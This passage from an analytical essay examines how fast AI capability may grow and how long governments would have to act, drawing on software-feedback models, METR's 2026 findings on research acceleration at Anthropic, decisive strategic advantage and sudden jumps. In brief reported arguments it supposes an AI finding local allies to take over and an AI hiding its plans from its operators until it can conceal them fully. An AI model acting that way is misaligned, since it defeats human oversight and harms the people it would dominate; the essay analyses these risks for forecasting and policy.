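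The formula also gives the length of windows. Suppose each window spans six doublings of software, where a doubling is any improvement worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. With every other input at its median, the windows would last:

| Window | Initial speed-up of 2 | Initial speed-up of 8 (median) | Initial speed-up of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.4 months | 2.1 months | 16 days |
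| Second | 7.8 months | 2.0 months | 15 days |
| Third | 9.1 months | 2.3 months | 17 days |
| Fourth | 14.6 months | 3.6 months | 28 days |
| Fifth | 40 months | 10 months | 76 days |

In the median case, four windows close within ten months. A government that started an 18-month process on the first day would finish two months before the fifth window closes.

Most of the shortening comes from the initial speed-up. The second doubling takes 97% as long as the first at the median values, and 74% as long with the most explosive combination in the ranges. The accelerating example in the previous section, where each doubling took 70% as long as the one before, is more extreme than anything in this model. The fifth window is long because software is nearing its limit while the number of chips stays fixed. A real company would probably keep buying chips, which would shorten the window.

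### Experiments and harder ideas

One objection is that AI researchers need to test their ideas by training models. A company with 900 times as much research labour but the same chips can't run 900 times as many tests.

The model allows for this to some extent. With its central values, 900 times as much labour makes software progress only 15 times as fast. But it assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing computing power, though less and less efficiently, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this assumption is important. If researchers can't substitute for chips in this way, progress reaches a ceiling that adding more AI researchers can't raise.

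As support, they cite interviews by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast takeoff. AI researchers said that with a tenth of their computing power they would progress about 40% more slowly. That loss is small for such a large cut, which suggests researchers could choose experiments better or run them at a smaller scale. But these were guesses about a tenfold change in computing power, and they tell us little about a 900-fold change in labour.

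Erdil and Barnett, whose scepticism Davidson and Houlden discuss, doubt that a software explosion would last more than one factor of ten. That is about 3.3 doublings, or roughly half a six-doubling window. If they are right, the software loop might shorten only one window, and the length of later windows would depend on chips and factories.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that the hypothesis depends on implausible assumptions about growth, because good ideas become harder to find and because a process that speeds up in most places still has to wait for its slowest part. The first point rules out acceleration only if ideas become harder to find quickly enough to push r below 1. Chip research has needed more and more people, yet r for chips has been about 5, and nobody knows whether r for software is below 1. The point about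 slow parts seems to me stronger than it appears in the model, where the only slow part is a fixed stock of chips.

 The model also assumes that nobody stops the research to check that a new system is safe or to understand what it has done.

Davidson and Houlden modeled two other concerns. In one variant, the company has to use some of its software gains to make training runs faster, because it must produce new models more and more often. In the other, AI gradually speeds up research before it can do all of the research itself. Neither variant changes the main results much.

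### How fast AI was improving in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely shared measure of the pace of AI progress. It gives models tasks that people have also done and estimates each model's "time horizon", the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. In January METR (2026) released a new version with more tasks. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that release, horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a large share of spending on computing power.

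The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the tasks are nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take almost 15 months. So the measure is more useful for estimating how long a window will last than for telling whether it has opened.

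METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. This matters for the software loop because AI can't take over research completely until it can choose what is worth studying.

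The most direct evidence about the loop comes from Anthropic. The company's public August report said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR staff then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data.

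METR's report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the faster rise, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

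Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster.

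The public figures are also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index may exaggerate the real improvement, or that growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its rivals. It also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

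Even if METR is right, a twofold speed-up doesn't show that r is above 1, because it is evidence about the one-off gain from using AI in research. Companies also keep adding chips, which makes it hard to see what the software loop would do by itself. But the figure does bear on Davidson and Houlden's model, which assumes that software accounts for half of recent progress. If progress from computing power kept its old pace and AI caused 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration, AI has already made software progress about 2.4 times as fast. This is above the bottom of their range for complete automation, although people still direct the research. Some of the explosion's easy gains may therefore come before the model's starting point.

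Records of everyday research look less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 35% of the work of launching them. Naam calculates from the company's data that its AI reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes, while extrapolating from benchmarks gives a length 33 times as long. He also finds that the length of real-world tasks the AI can do at this reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

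Forecasters have mostly responded to the METR report by expecting faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Lifland's median date for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The disputed range matters to a government that needs 18 months to act. If capability doubled every four months before the acceleration, a six-doubling window lasted 24 months. At 1.3 times that pace, it lasts 18.5 months, just long enough. At 1.4 times, the estimate for all developers, it lasts about 17 months, and at 1.9 times, less than 13. These figures apply to windows that close when AI masters well-specified tasks. A window could stay open longer if closing it takes the kind of judgement that METR's newer tasks test, or the reliability that Naam looks for in everyday work.

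## How a lead over rivals can close a window

The calculations so far assumed that the whole world has the same level of AI capability. In practice, one company or country is usually ahead of the others. If it gets far enough ahead, it can settle an arrangement before anyone else has the means to object. The window then closes for its rivals, while the leader can still choose what to do.

### What a six-month lead is worth

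Suppose a leader and a follower improve their AI along the same curve, with the follower some months behind. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time). A six-month lead is half a doubling if capability doubles every 12 months, but six doublings if it doubles every month.

| Doubling time | Leader's capability relative to the follower's | Share of a six-doubling window that passes before the follower reaches the opening level |
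|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | One-twelfth |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | A quarter |
| 1 month | 64 times | All of it |

If AI capability doubles every month, the leader has AI that can run an army and a police force on the day its rival first has AI good enough to make an AI-enforced constitution realistic. If capability doubles every 12 months, the rival gets AI that good with five and a half years of the window left.

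If each doubling comes sooner than the last, a lead of fixed length becomes more valuable over time. In the earlier example, the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. If a follower starts on that path six months after the leader, the leader's AI is 3.2 times as capable as the follower's at that point. Less than six months later, when the leader completes its sixth doubling, its AI is 21 times as capable as the follower's.

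### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls a large enough lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other superiority for one actor to dominate the world completely. Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 7* his argument that a fast takeoff would probably produce one. In the past, leading projects have been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If takeoff lasted only days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before the second one started. Even if the two overlapped, accelerating progress could leave the second project far behind when the first reached superintelligence.

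Bostrom also lists factors other than speed that affect the gap. It would be smaller if ideas spread easily, or if a government regulated the project or took its gains. It would be larger if a larger lead made it easier to stay ahead, or if AI removed the problem of disloyal people.

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. It is unclear whether it could have. In the discussion below Grace's summary, one reader thought it could have, by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use a decisive strategic advantage.

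Christiano, who wrote a reply for the same page, thinks technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate others, because even a group with better technology does less research than the rest of the world and usually earns more by selling the technology than by keeping it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

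That is 13.3 doublings. If productivity rose in step with AI capability, the team would need a lead of 13 years if capability doubled every 12 months, 4.4 years if it doubled every 4 months, and 13 months if it doubled every month. A project with a hundred times the budget would need only 6.6 doublings, or less than seven months at the fastest rate. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but he doubted that changes would be so fast.

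Nobody knows how large the ratio has to be. Grace's readers also discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions of people. The Spanish had better weapons, but they were also helped by diseases to which they were immune and by local allies who wanted to overthrow the rulers. Kokotajlo answered that an AI trying to take over could find local allies too. If he is right, the AI could need a much smaller lead in technology than Christiano's calculation suggests.

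### Whether a gradual takeoff could do the same

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate even if the future matches Christiano's picture of it, "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He put the chance at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo starts with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. No country did so because its rivals were never 30 years behind. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be.

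Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo thought a leading AI project could keep one, because spies and leaks would not become 10 to 100 times faster, and because investors already let AI companies lose money for years. DeepMind had never made a profit. Britain failed to stop its early industrial inventions from leaving the country, but he thought secrets were much harder to keep in a whole economy than in one company.

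Kokotajlo's scenario has a numerical mistake. The leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for a six-month lead to be equivalent to 30 years.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later described a more serious problem that he had found himself. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a follower lacks 90 of the leader's ideas and discovers 30 a month, it is three months behind. If everyone starts making discoveries ten times as fast, the same 90 ideas put the follower only nine days behind.

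Whether this happens depends on where the leader's ideas come from. If every project does its own research in secret, the lead stays the same length, like the gap in seconds between two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from published research, the follower gets them too, and the lead quickly shrinks. In terms of the table above, a leader that keeps a constant 1.4-fold advantage has a six-month lead when capability doubles every 12 months, but a two-week lead when it doubles every month.

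The 64-fold advantage therefore depends on the leader doing most of the important research itself and keeping it secret. That is more plausible if AI systems inside one company do the research than if progress is spread across the economy. Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument, but still thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

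### A model of two competing economies

A leader might also become dominant just by growing faster. Davidson points out in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025) that the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without acting aggressively or breaking international norms. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma models when a temporary lead would turn into lasting economic dominance. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage, and no policy realistically open to the follower can restore the balance.

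The model tracks three gaps between two blocs, a leader and a follower. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how widely their economies use it. The hardware gap, h, is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy available to run it. All three are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0 means the blocs are equal and a gap of 0.7 means the leader's level is about twice the follower's.

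Each year, the gaps change as follows:

change in x = φ + λx × x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)

change in z = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h, if z is larger than h)

change in h = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

Here φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head starts in each area, which fade after a set period, and y is the income gap. y equals x + z if investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful. If investment responds slowly, income takes longer to reflect the leader's better technology.

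| Symbol | What it controls | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether a technology gap widens by itself (above 0) or fades (below 0) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How quickly a deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How quickly a hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
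| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The leader can pull away in three ways. In one of them, λx is above 0, so better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can, and the gap always widens eventually. Sytsma describes this as similar to an intelligence explosion.

If λx is below 0, the leader can still pull away through a "development flywheel", in which wider use produces data that improves the AI, and better AI leads to wider use. This works if hardware is plentiful and βρ > λxλz, where βρ measures the strength of the feedback between technology and use, and λxλz measures the strength of the forces that close the two gaps.

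When hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on more chips and data centres, use more AI, learn from using it and earn still more. If investment is quick, the gap between leader and follower widens when βμ > λx(λh + μ). Scarce hardware may therefore protect the leader, because the follower can't afford to catch up.

Scarce hardware can also hold the leader back, as in one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, where λx, λz and λh are all −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the flywheel would run away because βρ (0.08) exceeds λxλz (0.0225). With scarce hardware, the gap stays bounded because βμ (0.01) is less than the 0.015 needed for a runaway.

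### How often the leader pulls away

Many of these parameters have never been measured, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing every uncertain parameter at random from its range, with all values equally likely. Each simulation used one of four head-start lengths and either quick or slow investment.

| Head start | Gap eventually closes: quick / slow investment | Leader is at least 100 times richer by year 20: quick / slow investment |
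|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

A leader with 100 times the follower's income could spend 10% of its income on hardware each year, which is as much as the follower earns in ten years. But in the simulations where the gap neither closes nor grows this large, the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

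The length of the head start barely affects how often the gap closes, because closing depends on the feedback after the head start has faded. But a longer head start makes a hundredfold gap within 20 years more likely. Slow investment mostly delays the gap.

In 96% of the simulations that reach a hundredfold gap, λx is above 0, and these simulations take about ten years on average to reach it. The other routes are slower and much rarer. 80 simulations reach the gap through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the flywheel alone. Leaders that start with the flywheel usually run short of hardware as they use more AI, and reinvestment then matters more.

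### Trying to stop the leader

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. One option, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and infrastructure construction. Another, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar restrictions to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

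| Measure | Hundredfold gap prevented when λx is above 0 | Hundredfold gap prevented when λx is below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial fails to prevent the gap, it still delays it by an average of 1.3 years if AI progress reinforces itself and 6.9 years if it doesn't. The figures for the slower routes are rough because they come from only about 80 simulations.

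Starting denial before the leader is five times richer helps most when λx is above 0. Strong denial that starts early then prevents a hundredfold income gap in about a quarter of cases, but its success rate falls quickly as the gap grows. On the slower routes, strong denial works almost as well when it starts late, but weak and medium denial become less effective.

Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial may matter more than its strength. This fits the self-reinforcing cases better than the slower ones. In the slower cases, switching from weak to strong denial without changing the timing raises the success rate from 30% to 93%. Slower routes also give governments more time to work out what is happening and agree on strong measures.

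Denial does badly against self-reinforcing progress partly because the model assumes it has a small effect. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.5, so in most of these cases λx stays above 0 and the gap keeps widening. Export controls or other measures might work far better if they could slow the leader's research by much more than the model assumes.

### What the percentages depend on

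The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The range for λx matters most. Its values are drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and that choice alone makes AI progress reinforce itself in about 62.5% of the simulations.

Overall, 51% of the simulations reach a hundredfold gap. About 78% of those with self-reinforcing progress do, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who gave self-reinforcing progress only a 10% chance, but accepted the rest of the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%.

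The upper limit on λx is a rough guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated AI research would make software progress four times as fast, then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps only a quarter of the speed-up as an advantage after ideas spread. This gives a limit of about 0.5. At that rate, the technology gap, acting alone, doubles every 17 months.

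This helps explain why even the explosive cases take years. If the leader kept the whole speed-up, the same calculation would give a limit of about 2.1, and the technology gap would double every four months. The model also measures dominance by income, which depends on building hardware and getting businesses to use AI. A country could have AI good enough to win a war or enforce a constitution long before it was 100 times richer, so the ten-year average doesn't estimate how long a window would last.

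Sytsma's model leaves out trade between the blocs, except for capital flows. If the leader sold AI-intensive products to the follower, both might become richer, and the follower might have less reason to develop its own. The model also assumes that AI always does what its operators want. If the leader lost control of its AI, it could not decide anything, even with a large lead in income.

The main simulations also do not allow the follower to catch up faster as it falls further behind, although a larger gap leaves more to copy. Sytsma notes that adding this effect could turn an endlessly widening gap into a very large but limited one. Even a gap that widens endlessly in the simulations might not be permanent in reality, because wars, new alliances or political changes could alter the feedback. A decisive economic advantage therefore makes lock-in easier for the leader but does not guarantee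 it.

### Spreading ideas, theft and coalitions

Followers can keep a window open if they catch up before it closes. Historically, technology has spread too slowly to help them much in a short window. Sytsma gives the example of a technology gap that halves every five years. Such a gap would shrink by about 56% during a six-year window, 24% during a two-year window and 7% during a six-month window.

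A rival can catch up faster by stealing an AI model than by developing its own. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, but it still needed four more years to make a bomb. A rival that copied an AI model's weights could use the model as soon as it had enough chips to run it. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to win the race, warned in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that China had a clear path to being competitive unless American AI companies greatly improved their security.

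Suppose a follower does no research and steals the leader's best model once a year. Just before each theft, the leader's best model is 2 times as capable as the follower's if capability doubles every 12 months, 8 times as capable if it doubles every 4 months, and 4,096 times as capable if it doubles every month. With monthly doubling, the leader goes through two complete six-doubling windows between thefts.

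People disagree about whether theft and leaks would speed up along with AI progress. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant argues that stopping technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by a small group that had staged a coup or by an American-led bloc. Another replies that people leak and spy at a human pace, so if China progressed 100 times as fast as normal, its ideas would not reach the United States 100 times as fast. The reply seems right for leaks that depend on people changing jobs or talking, but it is less convincing for stolen weights, because one theft can transfer everything the leader's model has learned.

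The leader may also choose to sell its technology. Grace notes that AI systems could together be far more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, if many different people and organisations controlled them. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the leader no longer selling its best work. A company with patient investors could afford to hold back its best work for a few years, but this would be harder for a company that needed revenue to buy its next generation of chips.

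Rivals can also combine against the leader. If each follower were six months behind and their capabilities simply added up, matching the leader would take two followers when capability doubles every 12 months, three when it doubles every 4 months, and 64 when it doubles every month. Real coalitions would do worse, because their members would have to agree on who runs the project and what to share.

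Kokotajlo thinks a coalition to share AI research would be harder to form than a trade embargo, because a few talented people talking face to face do much of the research. He also argues that a successful coalition is just another project that could gain a decisive strategic advantage. But who controls the project matters a lot for lock-in, because ten governments that jointly control the leading AI would still have to bargain over a constitution, whereas a single company or ruler could write one alone.

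Suppliers have influence even if their own AI is far behind. *AI's economic winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicts that some countries will keep power over others by dominating an input that AI needs, even if they gain little from AI more broadly. But if the Netherlands withheld new chipmaking machines, that would not immediately stop a leader from improving its software on chips it already had.

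It's hard to tell how much these forces are limiting the lead in 2026. Sytsma tries head starts of between three months and two years rather than estimating the current lead. Ramez Naam attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to catching up with rivals. If he's right, a company can still close a gap within about a year while AI is speeding up research. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, partly to avoid helping other developers, which is a small example of the secrecy Kokotajlo's argument depends on.

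Capability measurements are too imprecise to reliably show which developer is ahead. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spans almost 15 months of progress if time horizons double every four months, so one developer could lead another by six months without the estimates clearly showing it.

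## What sudden jumps and undisclosed progress do to a window

Most of the calculations so far are based on the assumption that AI capability rises smoothly and that everyone can see it. If capability jumps, or if a company keeps its best AI to itself, a window can open and close before outsiders, such as governments, know about it.

### Four combinations of speed and continuity

A takeoff can be slow or fast, and either kind can be continuous or include a sudden jump, which gives four cases. Suppose capability doubles every 12 months in a slow takeoff and every month in a fast one, and a window again lasts six doublings. In the cases with a jump, AI becomes eight times as capable overnight, just as the window is about to open, so three of the six doublings are over before anyone can react.

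| Takeoff | Can people see the window coming? | Time left to act | Does early experience carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and smooth | Yes | 6 years | Mostly |
| Slow with a jump | No | 3 years | Poorly across the jump, better afterwards |
| Fast and smooth | Yes, if they follow the trend | 6 months | Partly, but there is little time to learn from it |
| Fast with a jump | No | 3 months | Very little |

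In the slow takeoff with a jump, the jump surprises a government that needs 18 months to act, but the government still has time for two decisions. In the fast, smooth takeoff, the government can predict when the window will open, but it has to start work a year before it opens. A jump of six doublings would close the window immediately at either speed.

A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) to show how takeoff speed affects learning from mistakes. Developers now fix a jailbreak in the next version. They could keep doing so in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to fix every such weakness before release, because the AI could soon be too powerful to modify safely. After a sudden jump in capability, the old fixes may also be unsuitable for the new system. A police force that has spent five years supervising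 AI that follows simple instructions may have learned little about supervising AI that makes its own plans.

Jumps are also separate from intelligence explosions. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* sorts several writers' views by whether they expect each. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of a sudden takeoff, expects both. Christiano expects an intelligence explosion without a jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but he thinks the economy could start doubling every few weeks or months.

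### Whether weaker AI will give a warning

Christiano expects AI that could make the world economy grow by 50% a year to arrive some years before AI that could make it grow by 100%. One reason he gives is that if a company could raise enough money to train AI that could take over the world, someone else could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier, trained AI that would merely transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. If he is right, the most important windows would open after weaker AI had already changed the world and alarmed people.

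Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that weaker systems would exist but might not prepare anyone, because they might come only hours or months before stronger ones, or do nothing impressive. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that people have but have had less than 10% of people's effect on the world. Christiano's answer is that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies are trying to make useful AI at every stage. Yudkowsky thinks the example still shows that a small change in design can add a huge range of abilities at once.

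He also expects regulation to hide the intermediate stage. If approval takes years, it makes little difference whether AI designs a vaccine in an hour or a day. An AI that could hide 95% of a plan from its operators would have a reason to do nothing suspicious until it could hide the whole plan.

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction has practically died out after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, the reaction is about 22,000 times as strong. But a generation of neutrons lasts a fraction of a second, while a cycle of AI research can take months. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, with p at 0.3, a doubling that takes 4 months is followed by one of 4.1 months if r is 0.9 and 3.9 months if r is 1.1. The pace would hardly change at first when r passed 1. So the nuclear comparison is a weak argument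 for a sudden jump, but people could also easily miss the moment when progress starts to accelerate.

Christiano expects big leaps mainly in areas where few people have tried hard. He thinks progress in the game of Go sped up because DeepMind, a large laboratory, took over from individual programmers. An industry that has already invested trillions of dollars would have fewer easy gains left. He accepts that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if an industry that had spent $100 billion in its whole history spent $1 trillion in a single year. He also thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day start doing so.

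Christiano expected AI to double the productivity of AI research at some stage before a takeoff was complete. METR's 2026 estimate for Anthropic is close to that, although it covers one company and well-specified tasks. It is less clear that this stage will last long enough for governments to act. Christiano suggested in 2021 that the next doubling of research speed might take only six months, the one after that three months, and so on, which adds up to 12 months. A government that began an 18-month process at the first doubling would finish six months too late, even without a sudden jump in progress.

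### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for technologies that might have made sudden progress. It took measures such as the longest bridge span, extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years early each new record came. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

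Across 38 trends, the researchers found 88 discontinuities, or sudden jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were equal to at least a hundred years. Many of the discontinuities were in trends too noisy or short to show what people should have expected. Only ten events clearly broke from a trend by a century or more. One was the invention of nuclear weapons. Explosives had become roughly four times as powerful for their weight over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives.

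The study's two AI trends, for chess and image recognition, had no discontinuities of ten years or more. But a much smaller jump could close a window. If capability doubles every 4 months, a jump of six doublings could close a two-year window, and AI Impacts would not have counted it because it puts AI only two years ahead of its trend. The largest departure from trend in the chess data was about four years, twice the length of that window.

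The study doesn't give a reliable probability either. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper limit. The estimate also depends on whether you count by years or by records. The average trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps per year, which would make the chance of one in a two-year window about 0.2%. But such jumps made up an average of 1.4% of new data points. If AI set 50 records during those two years, that rate would suggest a chance of about 50%.

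What counts as a jump also depends on the trend people expected. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if that growth was accelerating, as the data suggest. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate will likewise find fewer jumps.

Grace (2020) noticed in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it, about 14 times as fast. If progress sped up that much, a six-year window would shrink to about five months. Grace describes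 the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds for AI, a government that misses one window because of a jump should expect the next one to be shorter.

### Crossing a threshold in one step

Some of the historical jumps came from steady progress that made no difference until it reached a threshold. After 1903, aeroplanes gradually flew faster and further, but ships still held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic because no plane could fly that far. In 1919 one crossed nonstop, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks people who watched the trend in rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came with the first intercontinental missile in 1957.

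AI could take over an army in the same way. Suppose generals refuse to let AI command troops until it makes almost no serious mistakes. By the time it meets that standard, it may already plan much faster than any human officer, so the army might replace most of its commanders after a single decision. An observer could see this coming by tracking the AI's mistakes in exercises, but not by counting AI commanders, because there would be none until the window had nearly closed.

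A jump could also come from adding one missing part. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software. A copy that is 99% finished might do almost nothing useful. The last breakthrough could also make a huge difference if AI needs only one or two more to reach human level, but much less if it needs a hundred of similar size. One project would probably make the final breakthrough first, so a jump would tend to give it a large lead as well as surprise everyone else.

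Test scores can make steady progress look like a jump. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test that people can solve completely, in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, about 125 times as high, on the same harness (the software that connects a model to the test).

An invented test shows how this could happen without any jump in ability. Each game takes 50 moves, and a single mistake loses it. The AI improves steadily, halving its chance of a mistake every two months.

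| Month | Chance of a mistake on each move | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | Practically none |
| 2 | 20% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 5% | 8% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 10 | 1.25% | 53% |

In the example, the score barely moves for four months, then rises above 50% over the next six. ARC-AGI-3 scores may have risen for other reasons, such as developers working harder on that kind of problem. Either way, the score alone can't show that AI in general made a leap, and the broader index that METR used for Anthropic rose only about twice as fast as before. A score near zero is also poor evidence that a window is far away. In month 4, the AI has made two of the five improvements in the table but still loses 99.5% of its games.

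### Progress inside a company

Progress can be smooth inside a company and still look like a series of jumps to everyone else. Suppose a company's AI doubles in capability every four months, but the company releases a new model only every six. Each release is then 2.8 times as capable as the last. If the AI doubles every month instead, each release is 64 times as capable, and a six-doubling window can open and close between two releases. The company's leaders could use that window without anyone outside knowing it existed.

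Yudkowsky thinks the most dangerous AI will probably be a research prototype, because prototypes can be far ahead of anything a company is ready to sell. In his example, the company that ends the world could also have built a true self-driving car with the same technology, but the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved the car. Christiano doubts that such a powerful prototype would appear suddenly, since earlier versions should already have been valuable. His argument is strongest when companies compete for customers, and weaker in a case Kokotajlo describes, a cold war in which the leading countries keep most of their best AI research off the market.

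Outside inspectors can reduce the problem, but only for people who learn their findings. A legislature that relied on the redacted public version of METR's report on Anthropic would know that research had sped up, but would have little evidence for judging how soon a window might close.

### Indicators that lag

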